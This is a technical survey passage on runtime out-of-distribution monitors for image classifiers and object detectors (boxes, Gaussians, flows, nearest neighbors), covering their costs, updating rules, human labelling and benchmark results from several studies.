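The example is a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, with d = 512 neurons in the monitored layer, ten classes and n = 50,000 training vectors. The box monitor in the table has k = 70 boxes per class, as in the design by Yahiaoui and colleagues. The flow has eight coupling layers with 128 hidden neurons, the size used in *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials. The flow's row assumes that the small networks s and t have one hidden layer each.

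| Monitor | Numbers stored | In this case | Comparisons or multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-neuron Gaussians | 2d per class | 10,240 | 1,024 |
| Joint Gaussian, shared covariance | d², plus d per class | 267,264 | 267,264 |
| Boxes | 2dk per class | 716,800 | up to 71,680 |
| Flow | the weights of s and t | about 1.05 million | about 1.05 million |
| Nearest neighbor | nd | 25.6 million | 25.6 million |

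At four bytes per number, the monitors take between 41 kilobytes and 102 megabytes. The boxes need more memory than the joint Gaussian but less computation, because the monitor checks only the predicted class. Averaging the box score over all ten classes would require up to 716,800 comparisons. The joint Gaussian has to consider every class, but it needs only one multiplication by a large matrix. If W is a matrix with Σ⁻¹ = WᵀW, then

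M_c² = ‖Wv − Wμ_c‖²

so the program computes Wv once and compares it with ten stored vectors Wμ_c.

Richer versions of either approach need much more storage. With the channel summaries for convolutional layers, the box monitor would store about 5 million numbers. A Gaussian mixture with 70 components per class and full covariance matrices would store 184 million, seven times as many as the training vectors contain.

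A Gaussian or a flow stays the same size as training data is added, while a nearest-neighbor monitor grows in proportion to the data. The size of a box monitor depends on how the designer chooses k. Yahiaoui and colleagues use about √n boxes for a class with n images, while *BAM* puts a fixed number of vectors in each cluster, so its number of boxes grows in proportion to the data.

*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) calls the comparison with the entire training set a crucial drawback of nearest-neighbor methods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) states that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images, but the vectors must still be stored. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025), a density method that keeps every training vector, along with extra statistics of similar size, used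 8 gigabytes of memory. The Mahalanobis monitor added negligible time to the network's own running time. Boxes are also quick, taking under a millisecond per image on a laptop in the 2020 experiments.

### Updating a monitor

To make a box include a new vector v, a program sets

lᵢ ← min(lᵢ, vᵢ) and uᵢ ← max(uᵢ, vᵢ)

for every neuron, without using any old data. It can't undo this step. Suppose a neuron's training values are 2, 2.5, 3 and 9, and an engineer discovers that the image behind the 9 was mislabeled. The upper limit should fall to 3, but the box consists only of the limits 2 and 9, so the program needs the old training vectors to find the right value.

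A box keeps growing as it takes in new vectors. If a neuron's values follow a normal distribution, their range is typically about 6.5 standard deviations after a thousand inputs and 9.7 after a million.

A mean and a variance can be updated in one pass. When the m-th value v arrives, the program computes δ = v − μ and then sets

μ ← μ + δ/m
S ← S + δ · (v − μ)

using the new μ in the second line. The variance is S/m. If an engineer wants to remove a mislabeled image and still has its vector, the same arithmetic works in reverse. The monitor can also forget old values gradually, by giving each new one a fixed weight λ:

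μ ← μ + λδ
σ² ← (1 − λ)(σ² + λδ²)

With λ = 0.01, all data from before the last 300 inputs has a combined weight of 5%. If a new camera raises a neuron's values by one standard deviation, the fitted mean moves 95% of the way to the new mean after 300 inputs. A box that ran from −3.2 to 3.2 eventually extends up to about 4.2, but its lower limit stays at −3.2.

For a joint Gaussian, updating the inverse covariance matrix takes a number of operations proportional to d², while inverting the matrix again takes a number proportional to d³. A nearest-neighbor monitor only has to add or delete vectors. A flow needs further training, and training on new vectors alone can worsen its fit to the old ones. Retraining the network itself changes the activation vectors, so the designer generally has to rebuild any of these monitors.

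Updating a monitor also requires knowing which new inputs are familiar, and the monitor's own decisions are a poor substitute for that knowledge. Accepted vectors don't change a box, because they are already inside it. A Gaussian refitted only to accepted values becomes too narrow. If a monitor accepts values within two standard deviations of the mean, the standard deviation of the accepted values is 0.88 times the original, and the accepted range shrinks further with every refit.

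### Asking a person for labels

The inventors of the box monitor therefore proposed asking a person. Their method first appeared in *Into the Unknown* (2020), and Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023) extended it under the same title. It replaces the box's yes-or-no verdict with a distance. A program first applies principal component analysis to the activation vectors and then clusters them as before. For a cluster with center c and a box of radius rᵢ in direction i, the distance of a new vector p is

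max over i of |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ

The monitor raises an alarm if the smallest distance from a vector to any cluster of the predicted class exceeds a threshold, initially 1. For example, the vector (1.8, 2.5) has a distance of 1.6 from a cluster with center (1, 2) and radii 0.5 and 1, so the box would have to grow by 60% to include it.

Whenever the monitor raises an alarm, a person labels the input. What happens next depends on the label.

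- If the network was right, the alarm was false. Once fewer than 90% of alarms are correct, the program moves the cluster centers to fit the new data and raises the threshold for that class.
- If the input belongs to a new class, the program saves it. When it has enough examples, it gives a copy of the network a new output layer, retrains the copy and builds clusters for the new class.
- If the network confused two known classes, the program also saves the input, and it retrains the copy if accuracy falls below 95% of its original level.

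The rule for a false alarm at distance D changes the threshold T to

T + (D − T) · s*/s

Here s is the number of images of the class collected so far, and s* is the number needed to learn a new class, usually 5% of the average class size. With s* = 300 and s = 6,000, a false alarm at distance 1.6 raises the threshold from 1 to 1.03, so a single unusual image has little effect. But this rule never lowers the threshold, just as the rule for enlarging a box never shrinks the box.

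Kueffner and colleagues started each network with about half the classes in a dataset, then fed it a stream of images from all the classes. A person could label at most 5% of the dataset, or 10% for EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. The table shows the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over five runs, with the highest number of classes learned in brackets. The softmax monitor raised an alarm when confidence was below 0.9.

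| Dataset (all classes) | Graded monitor | Original boxes | Softmax | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 81% (10) | 60% (10) | 71% (10) | 48% (6) |
| Fashion-MNIST (10) | 74% (9) | 54% (9) | 70% (10) | 50% (8) |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 75% (10) | 61% (10) | 53% (10) | 41% (10) |
| Traffic signs (43) | 67% (37) | 70% (38) | 75% (34) | 29% (25) |
| EMNIST (47) | 81% (42) | 71% (47) | 69% (47) | 39% (47) |

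The graded monitor had the highest share of correct alarms on four of the five datasets, so the person checking them wasted the least time. This measure doesn't show how many new inputs a monitor missed. The graded monitor also queried the person less often as it adapted, which partly explains why it learned only 42 of the 47 EMNIST classes, while a monitor that raised alarms at random found all of them.

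The updated networks were sometimes much less accurate than networks trained on every class from the start. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 54% instead of 79%, but on traffic signs it was 87% instead of 88%. Retraining the MNIST network took 26 seconds on average, and rebuilding its monitor took 59 seconds. On CIFAR-10, rebuilding the monitor took 41 minutes, mostly because it used a more complex, nonlinear form of principal component analysis.

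Kueffner and colleagues also retrained networks to suit the monitor, by including each training image's distance as a term in the training loss. They reduced the weight of this term whenever classification accuracy fell. On traffic signs, the graded monitor then learned 42 classes instead of 37, with the same share of correct alarms. In separate tests without updating, the retraining mostly raised the detection rate, though false alarms sometimes increased too. The penalty in *Don't Collapse Your Features* also tightened the clusters, but it made detection worse.

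The experiments assume that someone can label images immediately and that about half the inputs initially belong to unknown classes. Neither is likely in a car. The comparison also didn't include a density monitor, so it doesn't show whether boxes suit this kind of updating better than Gaussians, whose formulas make forgetting easier.

### Many objects in one image

The monitors described so far judge one answer per image. An object detector may give dozens, because it draws a rectangle around each object it finds and assigns it a class. It is trained to treat everything else as background. An unfamiliar object therefore causes no error if the detector ignores it, but it causes a false detection if the detector assigns it a known class, such as when it reports a horse as a pedestrian.

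A monitor that checks each reported object can catch a false report of a pedestrian, but it can't warn about a sofa on the road that the detector has classified as background. *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions* (2026) checks the detector's outputs instead of its neurons, using the training labels and the consistency of successive images. A consistency check might reveal an object that disappears between two images, but not one that the detector never reported.

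### A Gaussian monitor for whole images

*Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues, 2022) adapted the per-neuron Gaussian monitor to PolyYolo, a detector trained on German street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Three of the four authors worked at Audi, but the experiments used public data and a public detector. Like the 2026 runway study by Dario and colleagues, the paper is research on an industrial task and does not report on a system in service.

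Hashemi and colleagues fitted one range per neuron to all images, regardless of what they showed, because separate ranges for each class made little sense in object detection. A pedestrian may fill a small part of the picture and so affect only a few neurons, and which neurons those are depends on where the pedestrian stands. The anomaly score is the share of neurons whose activations fall outside their ranges. The team fitted the ranges to 500 images and set the threshold by conformal calibration on 100 others, for a false alarm rate of about 5%.

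The table gives the number of images rejected out of 100 for two monitored layers. The altered images came from Cityscapes, and the attack changed pixels in the direction that most affected the detector's output.

| Images | Last leaky ReLU layer | Last batch normalization layer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar street scenes | 3 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
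| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100 | 100 |
| Attack, strength 0.02 | 65 | 61 |
| Attack, strength 0.04 | 92 | 89 |
| KITTI street scenes | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 street scenes | 100 | 100 |

The monitor did not detect the weakest noise, although that noise made PolyYolo miss many objects. Hashemi and colleagues considered this less critical because PolyYolo still found the large ones.

The perfect results on KITTI and A2D2 are harder to interpret. KITTI also consists of pictures taken from a car in a German city, so the monitor may have reacted to the camera or the image format, not to unfamiliar objects. The paper doesn't report how well PolyYolo did on these pictures, and if it did well, every alarm was unnecessary. The experiments also didn't test scenes that were ordinary except for one strange object, which might change too few neurons to raise an alarm.

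### Boxes for each detected object

*BAM*, by Wu and colleagues, checks every object that the detector reports. It works with Faster R-CNN, which first proposes up to 1,000 regions of the image that may contain objects and then classifies each one. A late layer produces a vector of 1,024 activations for each region. BAM builds boxes for each class from these vectors in the usual way, with an average of 100 to 300 vectors per cluster, and enlarges the boxes until they accept 95% of familiar objects.

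The experiments compared BAM with VOS, which fits one Gaussian to each class and retrains the detector using artificial outliers. The familiar data came from two driving datasets, BDD100K and KITTI, and the unfamiliar objects from three collections of general photographs. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar objects accepted, so lower is better.

| Familiar data | Network inside the detector | VOS | BAM |
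|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | ResNet-50 | 48.1% | 38.9% |
| BDD100K | ResNet-101 | 34.7% | 21.5% |
| BDD100K | RegNetX-4.0 | 41.3% | 37.8% |
| KITTI | ResNet-50 | 14.2% | 3.5% |
| KITTI | ResNet-101 | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| KITTI | RegNetX-4.0 | 11.0% | 7.5% |

BAM did better in 16 of the 18 individual tests. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the union of boxes, which can fit a class that forms several groups. A Gaussian mixture could also do this, so the result is better evidence for using many small regions instead of one large region than for using boxes instead of densities.

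On KITTI, BAM raised the average processing time from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds. On BDD100K, a monitor with 7,000 boxes for cars raised it from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds per image, an 11% increase. Those boxes contain 14 million limits, so if all 1,000 regions looked like cars, the program would need up to 14 billion comparisons, though a graphics processor can do many of them at once. The paper's introduction gives an overhead of 1.65%, which matches neither measurement.

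These figures aren't comparable with those of the Gaussian monitor, because one monitor checks images and the other checks objects, and KITTI is the unfamiliar dataset in one study and a familiar one in the other.

### Faulty test sets and a direct comparison

*Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (2025), from the BAM team, covers YOLO, a faster family of detectors. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the study to other detectors.

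A standard test set of unfamiliar images contained familiar objects. A separate detector, which recognizes over 500 categories, found them in 104 of the set's 1,852 images. These familiar objects made up about 13% of the objects that the tested detectors reported. A monitor that caught every unfamiliar object and correctly accepted 95% of familiar ones would therefore seem to miss at least 12% of the unfamiliar objects. Removing the faulty images lowered the measured miss rate by 9.9 percentage points for a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and by 5.6 points for one trained on BDD100K. The BAM experiments had used the same test set.

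The familiar data had the opposite fault, since about 17% of the BDD100K test images and 9% of those from PASCAL VOC contained unfamiliar objects. A designer who sets the threshold to accept 95% of all detections in these images may have to make it loose enough to accept some of the unfamiliar objects.

Wu and colleagues built new test sets of 1,000 near-OOD and 1,000 far-OOD images and compared several monitors on the same detectors. The table gives the share of unfamiliar detections each monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. RT-DETR is a transformer-based detector.

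| Detector and familiar data | Unfamiliar images | Boxes (BAM) | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, VOC | near | 49% | 67% | 57% |
| YOLOv10, VOC | far | 63% | 79% | 60% |
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | near | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | far | 75% | 92% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | near | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | far | 47% | 56% | 42% |
| RT-DETR, VOC | near | 39% | 49% | 40% |
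| RT-DETR, VOC | far | 50% | 53% | 49% |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | near | 74% | 79% | 54% |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | far | 72% | 79% | 56% |

The paper reports the same BDD100K figures for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR. These figures match only RT-DETR's detection counts, so the table omits the Faster R-CNN rows.

Boxes beat the Mahalanobis distance in eight of the ten rows, and nearest neighbor beat boxes in eight. The second result is more convincing because BAM's inventors ran the test. Some gaps are tiny. In the near-OOD row for YOLOv10 and BDD100K, the boxes accepted about 104 of the 133 detections and the Mahalanobis monitor 101. Nearest neighbor added only 0.30 milliseconds and 4 megabytes in these experiments.

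All three monitors still let through a large share of the false detections, and changing the detector helped more. Wu and colleagues retrained each detector with about 2,000 extra pictures of objects that resemble the known classes, and taught it to treat them as background. These are the numbers of false detections by YOLOv10 trained on BDD100K:

| Set-up | Near-OOD images | Far-OOD images |
|---|---|---|
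| Original detector | 701 | 666 |
| With a nearest-neighbor monitor | 363 | 371 |
| Retrained, no monitor | 133 | 85 |
| Retrained, with the monitor | 80 | 47 |

The retraining lowered mean average precision, a standard measure of a detector's accuracy on familiar objects, by about one percentage point. It also reduced a known fault in BDD100K detectors, which often mistook horses for pedestrians. Retraining with 100 pictures of horses cut these errors on other horse pictures from over 1,000 to about 300.
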